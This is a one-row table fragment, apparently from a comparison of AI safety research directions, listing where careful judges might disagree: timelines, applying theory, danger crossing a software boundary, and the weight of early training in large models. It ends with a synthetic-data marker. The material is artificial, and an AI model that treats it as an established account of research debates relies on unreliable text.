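| Where two careful judges would differ | How many years are left, and whether anyone will apply the theory | How much danger passes through the software boundary | Whether 2023 evidence justified a probe, and whether early training matters more in large models |
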